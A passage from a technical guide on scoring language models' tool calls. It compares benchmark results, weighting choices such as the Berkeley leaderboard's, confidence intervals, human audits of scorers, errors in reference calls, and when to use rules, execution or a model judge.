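- a spurious call, if the model calls a tool on a request that should have none (for some of these requests, only a call to one particular tempting tool counts)

A language model checks whether the arguments match the reference in meaning. It may accept aliases and equivalent types, so B and F would probably pass. E would count as a date error, C as a missing argument and H as a missed call.

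The labels don't overlap, so the success rate, the missed calls and the parameter errors add up to 100% of the requests that need a call. The fifth column below, calculated from Xu and colleagues' figures, gives parameter errors as a share of only the requests where the model called the right tools.

| Model | Success | Missed call | Parameter error | Parameter error, given the right tools | Spurious call |
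|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.6% | 14.0% | 18.5% | 21.4% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 17.7% | 17.4% | 21.1% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.9% | 18.3% | 18.8% | 23.0% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.8% | 24.3% | 20.9% | 27.6% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 33.7% | 17.1% | 25.8% | 33.2% |

Xu and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 has the lowest rate of parameter errors. It also misses a third of the calls, and a missed call can't have a wrong argument. Among requests where it called the right tools, it got the arguments wrong 25.8% of the time, and only Qwen did worse. Both columns are correct, but the fourth shows how many requests could succeed if their arguments were fixed, while the fifth shows how well the model fills in arguments once it has chosen the right tools.

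Overall accuracy mostly reflects the success rate, because five in six of the 3,000 requests need a call. Claude leads Gemini 68.2% to 67.8%. If the two kinds of request counted equally, Gemini would lead 73.2% to 69.3%, because it makes far fewer spurious calls. The right weighting depends on the share of requests that need no tool, which varies by product.

The mix of easy and hard items is another hidden weight in the score. Xu and colleagues rescored the models on a set with 60% easy items instead of the original 40%. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 49.2% to 70.4% and Claude's from 67.6% to 82.3%. Scores from different test sets therefore can't be compared, even if they use the same rule.

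Under the PluginEval rule, as Xu and colleagues define it, a request that needs a call succeeds when the model calls the required tools with the right arguments. Spurious calls count against the model only on requests that need no call. A model that books the Blue Door table and also cancels another booking would apparently pass.

The labels seem sound. Three human reviewers checked 300 of them and confirmed all those for missed and spurious calls, and 88% to 93% of those for parameter errors. A difference of a point or two between models in the parameter-error column may therefore come from the judge's mistakes.

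### Small errors add up

Accuracy per argument looks much better than accuracy per request. By the *q*ⁿ formula from the discussion of partial credit, a model with 95% accuracy per argument gets 0.95⁵ = 77% of five-argument calls entirely right, and 0.95¹⁰ = 60% of requests that need two such calls. To get 90% of those two-call requests entirely right, a model needs about 99% accuracy per argument.

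Real errors aren't independent, so the formula gives only a rough figure. If 100 calls with five arguments each contain 25 wrong arguments, accuracy per argument is again 95%. But 75 calls are right if each faulty call has one error, and 95 are right if each has five. Accuracy per argument is the same in both cases, so a report also needs the strict score to show how many calls were right.

### How much of a difference is chance

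A test set is a sample of the requests that a model might get, so its score would change somewhat with another sample. For a share *p* measured on *n* items, a common estimate of the 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A score of 90% on 200 items has a margin of 4.2 points, so the model's true rate could plausibly be from about 86% to 94%. With 800 items the margin is 2.1 points, since halving the margin takes four times as many items. The formula works badly for tiny samples and for scores close to 0% or 100%, where a Wilson interval is safer. Two of the eight Blue Door outputs passed, which gives a Wilson interval of about 7% to 59%.

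Partial credit needs a different method for calculating the confidence interval, because the marks aren't just 0 and 1. Karumuri and colleagues use the bootstrap, which draws thousands of new samples from the test results, each the same size as the original and allowing repeats, and calculates the mean of each. The middle 95% of those means form the interval.

```python
import random

def bootstrap_interval(scores, rounds=10_000):
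    n = len(scores)
    means = sorted(sum(random.choices(scores, k=n)) / n
                   for _ in range(rounds))
    return means[int(0.025 * rounds)], means[int(0.975 * rounds)]
```

The overall mean is 0.911, with an interval of 0.897 to 0.925. The two weakest tool sets scored 0.857 and 0.876, and their intervals mostly overlap, so it isn't surprising that they swap ranks under the harmonic mean. If several records come from one conversation, the code should draw whole conversations, or the interval will be too narrow.

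Two models that took the same test need to be compared item by item. Suppose one gets 180 of 200 items right and the other 174. Only the items that one model got right and the other got wrong help to separate them. If there are 20 such items and the first model wins 13, a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time, so the lead could easily be luck. If there are only six and the first model wins all of them, a fair coin would give a split that uneven about 3% of the time, so the same three-point lead is decent evidence. This comparison requires the results for each item, which is a good reason to publish them.

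### The Berkeley leaderboard's overall score

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard puts many of these choices into one published number. Version 4 sorts its test categories into five groups, and EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* gives the weights:

overall = 0.1 × non-live + 0.1 × live + 0.1 × irrelevance + 0.3 × multi-turn + 0.4 × agentic

The non-live items come from the researchers and the live ones from users, and scorers compare the model's calls on both with reference calls. The irrelevance items (called hallucination in EvalScope's formula) test whether the model refrains from calling a tool when none is relevant. Multi-turn items are longer conversations, and the agentic group covers web search and memory.

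LLM Reference's *BFCL* (2026), a third-party page that tracks the leaderboard, lists group scores from its April 12, 2026 update. These are three of the entries, with the agentic score calculated as the mean of web search and memory (77.50 and 55.70 for GLM-4.6).

| Group | Weight | GLM-4.6 | GLM-4.6, weighted | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-live | 10% | 87.56 | 8.756 | 81.85 | 90.33 |
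| Live | 10% | 80.90 | 8.090 | 70.39 | 78.68 |
| Irrelevance | 10% | 84.96 | 8.496 | 79.42 | 78.89 |
| Multi-turn | 30% | 68.00 | 20.400 | 28.12 | 44.62 |
| Agentic | 40% | 66.60 | 26.640 | 60.66 | 34.93 |
| Overall | | | 72.38 | 55.87 | 52.15 |
| With equal weights | | | 77.60 | 64.09 | 65.49 |

The page and the formula are both second-hand, but they agree. For all 12 models whose group scores the page gives, the weights reproduce the listed totals to within 0.01.

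GPT-5.2 ranks above Qwen3-235B because of its agentic score. Qwen is ahead on non-live, live and multi-turn items, and would lead by 1.4 points if all groups had equal weight. The total is of little use to a developer whose product, like the booking service, makes single calls, because the two groups that compare calls with references make up only 20% of it. Qwen leads by more than eight points on both.

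Averages within the groups add weights that the formula doesn't show. In EvalScope's sample output, the non-live score is the mean of four numbers, one of which is the mean of the scores for simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript. Simple Java calls therefore count for 10% × 1/4 × 1/3, or about 0.8% of the total. Each of the two web-search categories counts for 10%, twelve times as much.

The small weights also limit how far a collapse in one category can lower the overall score. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that one round of fine-tuning lowered a model's non-live accuracy by 57 points, which would take only 5.7 points off the overall score. The same training raised non-live irrelevance by 7 points and basic multi-turn accuracy by 9.5, which would add back about one point.

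An abstention group can reward a model that is bad at making calls. In a GitHub post, one of the benchmark's developers discusses this problem in an earlier version (HuanzhiMao, in *[BFCL] How should we calculate the overall accuracy for V2-Live dataset?*). That version averaged the live score over items, and 875 of its 2,251 items tested irrelevance. Since the scorer counts unreadable output as abstention, a model that never wrote a readable call could pass all 875 and score 39%. The developer called weighting by item count unfair for this reason. With version 4's weights, the same model would get at most 10 points for irrelevance. Models that can hardly call tools can still score high within the abstention group, and *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* treats such scores as outliers.

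A group of items may not measure what its name suggests. The four multi-turn categories carry 30% of the overall weight. Two of them, with half of that weight, centre on a turn where a function or a detail is missing and the model should ask for it. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) reports that the scorer skips that turn and decides the item on the remaining ones. So about 15% of the overall score comes from categories about asking that give no credit for it. GPT-5.4 scored 34.0% on the four categories, below open models of 9 and 27 billion parameters. The paper's alternative scores the decision to ask or act by pairing each item that calls for a question with one that calls for action. A model that always asks or always acts then gets 50.

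Missing results can distort the total most of all. According to the benchmark's PyPI page, a category that wasn't run appears as "N/A" in the results file but counts as 0 in the summary scores. If the agentic group weren't run, GLM-4.6's overall score would be 45.74. The web-search tests need a paid search service, and EvalScope warns that scores may be all zeros if the key is missing or the credits run out. *Small agents should know what their tools do* skips the web-search and memory groups and rightly gives no overall score. Its average of nine columns isn't comparable with leaderboard scores.

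Even complete totals may come from different test conditions. Several companies publish version 4 scores for their own models, and LLM Reference records the settings. Sarvam.ai excluded three live items, and InclusionAI ran its model inside Claude Code, a coding agent. Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1 scored 61.4 or 60.4 depending on the numerical precision of its weights. A one-point difference between two companies' totals is therefore no reason to prefer either model.

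### A layout for reporting

A useful report needs only two short tables. Suppose a developer tests a model on 250 requests for the booking service. A call is the right response to 200 of them, and the other 50 need none. The first table gives the strict scores, then each stage of the cascade with its own denominator:

| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict score, requests that need a call** | 150 of 200 | 75% (± 6 points) |
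| **Correct abstention, requests that need none** | 42 of 50 | 84% (± 10 points) |
| Tried to make a call | 192 of 200 | 96.0% |
| Output parsed | 188 of 192 | 97.9% |
| Right function | 184 of 188 | 97.9% |
| Schema-valid | 178 of 184 | 96.7% |
| Matched the reference | 150 of 178 | 84.3% |

The two strict scores stay separate because the developer chose the 200-to-50 split, and a combined score would depend on that choice. Each stage counts only the requests that passed the previous one, so a reader can see that 28 of the 50 failures on requests needing a call happened at the last stage. The five stage rates average 94.6%, which would be badly misleading as a headline score because a request must pass every stage. The product of the rates is 75%, the share of requests needing a call that passed all five.

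The second table weights errors by the harm they do, using invented weights. An error that software catches before anything runs has a weight of 1, since the model can usually try again.

| Error | Count | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No call, broken call or schema violation | 19 | 1 | 19 |
| Optional detail missing or not requested | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| Call made when none was needed | 7 | 5 | 35 |
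| Wrong function | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong restaurant, date or party size | 14 | 10 | 140 |
| All | 58 | | 262 |

Wrong restaurants, dates and party sizes make up a quarter of the errors but more than half of the harm. E belongs in the last row of errors and B and H in the first, nearly the reverse of how the plain average treated B and E. The counts need to appear beside the harm weights so that readers who disagree with the weights can use their own.

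The developer can check how much a conclusion depends on those penalties. Suppose a rival model has a strict score of 80% on the same 200 requests and the same results on the other 50, but all 40 of its failures are wrong restaurants, dates or party sizes. Its total is 436, so it does more harm despite the better strict score. If *c* is the penalty for each error in the last two rows, the rival does less harm only when 40*c* is less than 46 + 18*c*. That requires *c* to be below about 2.1, which would treat booking the wrong day as hardly worse than forgetting to ask for an outdoor table.

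Above both tables, the report should name the benchmark and its version, the rule for comparing values, whether the model ran in native or text mode, the decoding settings, and any categories the developer didn't run.

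## Testing the scorer against human judgement and execution

Every kind of scorer described so far can pass some wrong calls and fail some right ones. In an audit, people judge a sample of calls from real outputs, and the developer compares their judgements with the scorer's results to measure how often this happens.

### How to audit a scorer

The reviewers need a written definition of a right call before they start. B gives the party size as `"4"`, which is wrong if the call must follow the schema but may be right if only the booking matters. Reviewers with different definitions will disagree about B however careful they are. If the developer has a stand-in for the booking service, running B and F on it shows whether each call works. The reviewers can then concentrate on what a test run can't show, such as whether the customer wanted G's window seat.

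Reviewers should see the conversation, the tool definitions and the model's output, but not the scorer's verdict or the reference call. Reviewers who see "fail" look for a fault, and those who see the reference tend to treat every difference from it as an error. Calls the scorer passed and calls it failed should be shuffled into one list. Two people judge each call independently, and a third settles disagreements. Once the judgements are final, reviewers can look at the reference to find out why the scorer erred.

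Passes and failures need separate samples, because failures are usually scarcer and many of the scorer's mistakes are among them. Suppose a scorer passes 800 of 1,000 outputs. Reviewers judge all 200 failures and a random 400 of the passes. They decide that 88 of the failures were right and 3 of the passes were wrong. The 400 passes stand for all 800, so the developer doubles their counts:

| | Reviewers: right | Reviewers: wrong | Total |
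|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer: pass | 794 | 6 | 800 |
| Scorer: fail | 88 | 112 | 200 |
| Total | 882 | 118 | 1,000 |

The scorer rejected 88 of the 882 right calls, a false rejection rate of 10%, and accepted 6 of the 118 wrong ones, a false acceptance rate of 5%. It accepted 800 of the 1,000 calls in total, which would put the model's accuracy at 80%, but the actual accuracy is about 88%.

The false rejection rate is the share of correct calls that the scorer fails. It is easily confused with the share of failed calls that were correct, which is 44% here. Reviewing only the failed calls is also a mistake, because it misses every false acceptance and any corrections can only raise the score.

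The false acceptance rate is the less certain of the two because it depends on only three calls. The true number of wrong calls per 400 passes could plausibly be from one to nine, so the rate could be roughly 2% to 14%. The corrected accuracy would change by less than two points. But a developer who wants the scorer to block bad bookings needs a more precise false acceptance rate, and should review many more passes to get it. The developer can also take right calls, change one argument in each (for example, by swapping the day and month, as in E), and count how many still pass. This takes less work but only tests errors that the developer thought of.

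Overall agreement can look better than it is. The scorer and the reviewers agree on 906 of the 1,000 outputs, or 90.6%, but two judges who passed 80% and 88% of outputs at random would already agree on about 73%. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.906 − 0.729) / (1 − 0.729) = 0.65

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The developer should also calculate kappa between the two reviewers. If they often disagree, the developer should improve the definition of a right call before attributing disagreements to the scorer.

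### Correcting a score

The two error rates can also correct the score on a new set of outputs that nobody has reviewed. If *t* is the true accuracy, the scorer passes 90% of the right calls and 5% of the wrong ones, so:

observed score = 0.90 × *t* + 0.05 × (1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives the general formula:

corrected accuracy = (observed score + share of wrong calls rejected − 1) / (share of right calls accepted + share of wrong calls rejected − 1)

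If the observed score is 80%, the corrected score is (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.75 / 0.85, or about 88%. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The formula assumes that the error rates stay the same across models. They may differ, because a model that often rewords values will have more false rejections than one that copies them. For example, an observed score of 92% would give an impossible corrected accuracy of 102%, so either the 90% acceptance rate doesn't apply to that model or the excess is due to chance.

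Correcting a score also widens its margin of error. Dividing by 0.85 increases the margin by 18%, which is tolerable. If a scorer accepts 60% of right calls and 40% of wrong ones, the divisor is 0.2, which makes the margin five times as wide. That scorer needs to be fixed, because no correction formula will make its scores reliable.

### An audit of four benchmarks

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) compared the official verdicts of four tool-calling benchmarks with human verdicts. Three expert annotators reviewed the full records of 496 tasks, including the tool results and the final reply, and resolved their disagreements. The work took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per task.

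| Benchmark | What decides a pass | Model tested | Tasks | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail, simulated customer service | database state and checks on the reply | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| Berkeley, version 4 | tree comparison and simulator state | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| MCP-Atlas, tasks across many tool servers | a language-model judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
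| LiveMCPBench, similar tasks | a language-model judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |
| All | | | 496 | 92 (18.5%) |

The paper doesn't describe a blind review, so the annotators may have known the official verdicts. It also doesn't report how often the three agreed with one another. Some of the 92 disagreements could therefore be the annotators' mistakes.

The Berkeley figure of 20% is not an error rate for matching the arguments of a single call. The failures that the paper describes come from 50 multi-turn tasks, where the benchmark runs the model's calls in a simulator and compares the resulting state with the expected one. The official scorer marked 25 of the 50 as failures, 20 for a state mismatch and 5 for an empty response. Some mismatches were real, such as a missing action. In others, the state differed only in punctuation or in a field irrelevant to the task, or the scorer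 stopped before the model had corrected its own mistake. These faults arose in simulator comparisons, and all 200 results come from one model.

It also can't go into the correction formula, because the paper doesn't divide the 40 disagreements into false rejections and false acceptances. The model's score on those tasks should rise by 20 points if all 40 were false rejections, fall by 20 if all were false acceptances, and stay the same if they were split evenly.

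For τ²-Bench, the paper does separate the 11 disagreements into eight false rejections and three false acceptances. These partly cancel, so correcting all 11 changes the score by only 4.5 points. In one false rejection, the user canceled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The model correctly answered $708, but the scorer searched the reply for "1628", a total that included the canceled trips. (The paper lists this flight case under the retail benchmark, so its labeling may not be fully reliable.) In one false acceptance, the user wanted to return two orders, and the model passed the user to a human agent without returning anything. The scorer accepted this because the expected result was an unchanged database.

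The researchers also propose their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas. Ordinary code first checks facts, such as whether a calendar event exists. A language model then judges qualities that code can't check, such as the clarity of the reply, but it can't overrule a failed check. On 70 tasks with six models, the verdicts matched the reviewers' in 401 of 420 cases (95.5%). The reviewers passed 365 of the 420, so a scorer that passed everything would have matched them 87% of the time. The tasks also differ from those in the other four benchmarks, so the figures don't show that Tool-Veritas is the better scorer.

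All 19 disagreements were false rejections, and they fell unevenly:

| Model | Tool-Veritas | Reviewers | Corrected with the average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 66 of 70 (94%) | 66 of 70 (94%) | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58 of 70 (83%) | 64 of 70 (91%) | 87% |

The two models are eight tasks apart by the scorer's count but only two apart by the reviewers' count. The last column, calculated from the paper's totals, applies one false rejection rate to both models, and the rate is wrong for both. An audit should therefore include every model being compared.

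### Errors in the reference calls

A scorer can follow its rules and still mark a correct call wrong because the reference call is wrong. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) report this problem in CONFETTI, Amazon's set of 506 test points from human-written conversations, where some reference calls didn't match the conversations. They needed reliable labels from several benchmarks to train software that picks the cheapest model able to make a given tool call.

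The set was corrected in two rounds. In the first, GPT-5 read each conversation, the tool definitions and the reference call, flagged references that looked wrong, and suggested a replacement. A person then accepted the suggestion, rejected it or edited the entry by hand. The second round rechecked the edited entries.

They changed 71 reference calls, or 14.0%. The largest group, 21 calls, had a wrong value, such as a checking account number when the user had asked about savings. Another 14 called the wrong function. In one item, the user wanted an appointment at 4:20 PM Eastern, but the reference booked it for 09:20 UTC instead of 20:20 UTC.

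The researchers also changed the conversation in 86 entries, nearly always to add a missing year. For example, a user would ask to fly on 25 December, and the reference call would use 2023. A model that chose another year, or asked which year the user meant, would have lost the point. In total, 138 of the 506 entries (27%) needed one or both kinds of change. These flaws probably also help explain the earlier result that a judge looking for unsupported values accepted only 83.1% of the arguments in CONFETTI's own reference calls.

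New references for 14% of the items can change a model's score by at most 14 points, or 27 points with the reworded conversations included. The real effect is likely smaller, because models also get some of the corrected items wrong. GPT-5.3-chat scored 53% with the researchers' own checker. If it had failed all 71 items with new references before and then got 53% of them right, its score would have risen by about seven points.

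The person saw only the entries that GPT-5 flagged, so 71 is probably an undercount. The person also saw GPT-5's suggested answers, which may have pulled some corrections towards what an OpenAI model would write. This matters because six of the eight models in the study are OpenAI's.

The choice of checker mattered far more than the references. Agarwal and colleagues scored the same GPT-5.3-chat outputs with the Berkeley checker and with their own. Their checker ignores list order, accepts a missing argument if the tool's description gives the expected value as the default, and handles nested objects.

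| Data set | Items | Berkeley checker | Researchers' checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, single-turn | 2,351 | 84.13% | 86.73% |
| Hermes | 8,940 | 59.73% | 86.49% |
| Glaive | 83,814 | 43.99% | 88.46% |
| xLAM-60K | 60,000 | 17.35% | 82.32% |
| CONFETTI | 506 | 0.00% | 53.16% |

On Berkeley's own items, the two checkers disagreed 73 times, or 3.1%. The researchers' checker accepted 67 calls that the Berkeley checker rejected, and the Berkeley checker accepted the other 6. On the other data sets, the Berkeley checker failed large numbers of calls, partly because, like the port described earlier, it crashes on parameters of type `object`. Anyone who reuses a scorer on new data should audit it again.

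The 3.1% comes from comparing one program with another, so it isn't a human-measured error rate either. Both programs use the same references, so a wrong reference affects both. Neither this study nor the four-benchmark audit measured how many of Berkeley's single-call references are wrong.

The newer checker can also make mistakes. For strings of several words, it falls back on a small language model that measures similarity, and it accepts a score of 0.85 or more. Similarity models handle numbers badly, so it might well count "12 March 2027" and "13 March 2027" as the same date. Still, running both checkers is an easy way to start an audit. Reviewers can begin with the 73 calls on which the two disagree, then sample the rest for errors that both checkers make.

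### Replacing the rules with a judge

A language-model judge can recognize that "blue-door" and "Blue Door" are probably the same restaurant without anyone writing a rule. *UniACE*, which runs seven agent benchmarks with one shared set-up, gives its judge a separate prompt for each group of Berkeley items. The prompts differ from the Berkeley code and from one another. This is how two of them would probably treat the eight Blue Door outputs:

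| Output | Berkeley checker | Prompt for single-turn items | Prompt for live parallel items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass |
| B | fail | pass: 5 and "5" count as equal | pass: 100 and "100" count as equal |
| C | fail | pass, if the judge thinks seating isn't critical | fail, in most cases |
| D | fail | no rule for extra arguments | fail |
| E | fail | fail | fail |
| F | pass | probably pass | unclear: no rule for hyphens |
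| G | fail | no rule for extra arguments | fail |
| H | fail | fail | fail |

The single-turn prompt leaves D and G to the judge's discretion, although an invented phone number is one of the easiest faults for code to detect. A third prompt, for items where the model should call a tool, has the heading 'The "60% Pass Rate" Standard'. If this heading pushes the judge toward a 60% pass rate, it will bias the score.

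To validate the judge, two people labelled 300 records from several benchmarks, and a third settled disagreements. Gemini 3 Flash, the default judge, reached a kappa of 0.95 against these labels, compared with 0.97 between the two people. That is very good agreement, but the records cover many kinds of task, and the result doesn't measure how often the judge agrees with the original Berkeley checker.

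The published scores are not enough to answer that question. On the Berkeley single-turn items written by researchers, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 85.8% in the original benchmark and 69.7% in *UniACE*. On the items contributed by users, its score rose from 77.9% in the original to 80.6% in *UniACE*. *UniACE* also changed the prompts and the format of the calls along with the scorer, so the judge's share of these differences is unknown. Scoring the same saved outputs with both the judge and the original code would isolate the judge's effect. A developer who replaces rules with a judge should run this comparison first.

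Agarwal and colleagues tried a strong language model as a judge for their labels and rejected it because it was expensive, its verdicts varied, and it often accepted calls with subtly wrong values. This may be compatible with the high kappa in *UniACE*, because a judge can agree with people on most records and still miss small errors in arguments, which matter most for a tool-call scorer. Judges can also fail to follow their instructions, as the Agent Seer judge seems to have done with its rule for linked deductions.

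Vaghasiya and colleagues measured how much scores can vary when a judge is involved by running LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same model and the same 95 tasks. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% (55 to 73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If another model varied as much, a gap of up to about 15 points between two single runs could be due to chance.

Some of this variation comes from the model, which acted differently each time, but the scorer adds randomness in two places. For each task, it asks a language model to write a list of key points and then grade the record against that list, so two runs may apply different criteria to the same task. The default judge, GPT-4.1 mini, is also weaker than the model the benchmark's designers recommend. To measure the judge's share, a developer can save one set of outputs and score it repeatedly, first with fixed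 criteria and then with new ones each time.

### When to use rules, execution or a judge

| What the scorer has to check | Best method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| format, function name, schema, dates, numbers, identifiers | rules | a wrong reference, or a right value in a form the rule doesn't know |
| whether a call or series of calls gets the right result | execution on a stand-in service | faults in the stand-in |
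| free text, and policies written only as prose | a language-model judge | missed small errors, and verdicts that change between runs |

Rules are the best default for single calls with short, structured arguments. They give the same result every time and cost almost nothing to run, and a developer can find and fix the line that caused a mistake.

Execution is most useful when calls depend on one another. Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, generated artificial functions that return the correct number only if their inputs are exactly right, and otherwise a random wrong one. The model has to work out which functions to call, and in what order, to reach a target value. GPT-5 succeeded on 72.5% of tasks that needed five functions and 15.0% of those that needed twenty. Strong models usually wrote valid calls but passed on wrong or outdated values from earlier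 steps. A schema check would pass such calls, but executing them gives the wrong final number. Reminding GPT-5 of the earlier values at each step raised its success rate from 62.5% to 81.3%.

Scoring by execution also gives credit when a model recovers from a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues ran the Berkeley multi-turn items one turn at a time and compared the state and results after each turn with the expected ones. Depending on the model, 12% to 45% of correct turns included a failed call. A scorer that required every call to match a reference call would have rejected those turns.

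In the same experiment, a fault in the stand-in affected 98 of the 745 long-context items. The test software tried to add files that already existed and stopped with an error before any model had made a call. All eight models scored zero on these items, so the items looked impossibly hard. Running the reference calls through the stand-in first, from the same saved state the models will get, would catch this kind of fault.

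Live services are another source of error. In *UniACE*, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 24.5% on Berkeley's web-search items with the live web and 59.0% with saved pages. Some live sites blocked the model or had changed since the answers were written. The saved pages were also cleaner and shorter, which made them easier to read and explains part of the gap.

A judge is worth using when many different texts would be acceptable, but its task should be narrow. For `book_table`, rules can check the restaurant, date, party size and seating, while the judge reads only the `notes` field to decide whether the customer asked for what it contains. The judge may then catch G, but it can't excuse E's date. If the rules reject too many correct calls, such as B, the developer should change the rules rather than let the judge overrule them, because the next audit can measure exactly what the new rules do. The judge's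 prompt and model version should stay fixed throughout a comparison, and its passes and failures should be sampled separately for blind review.
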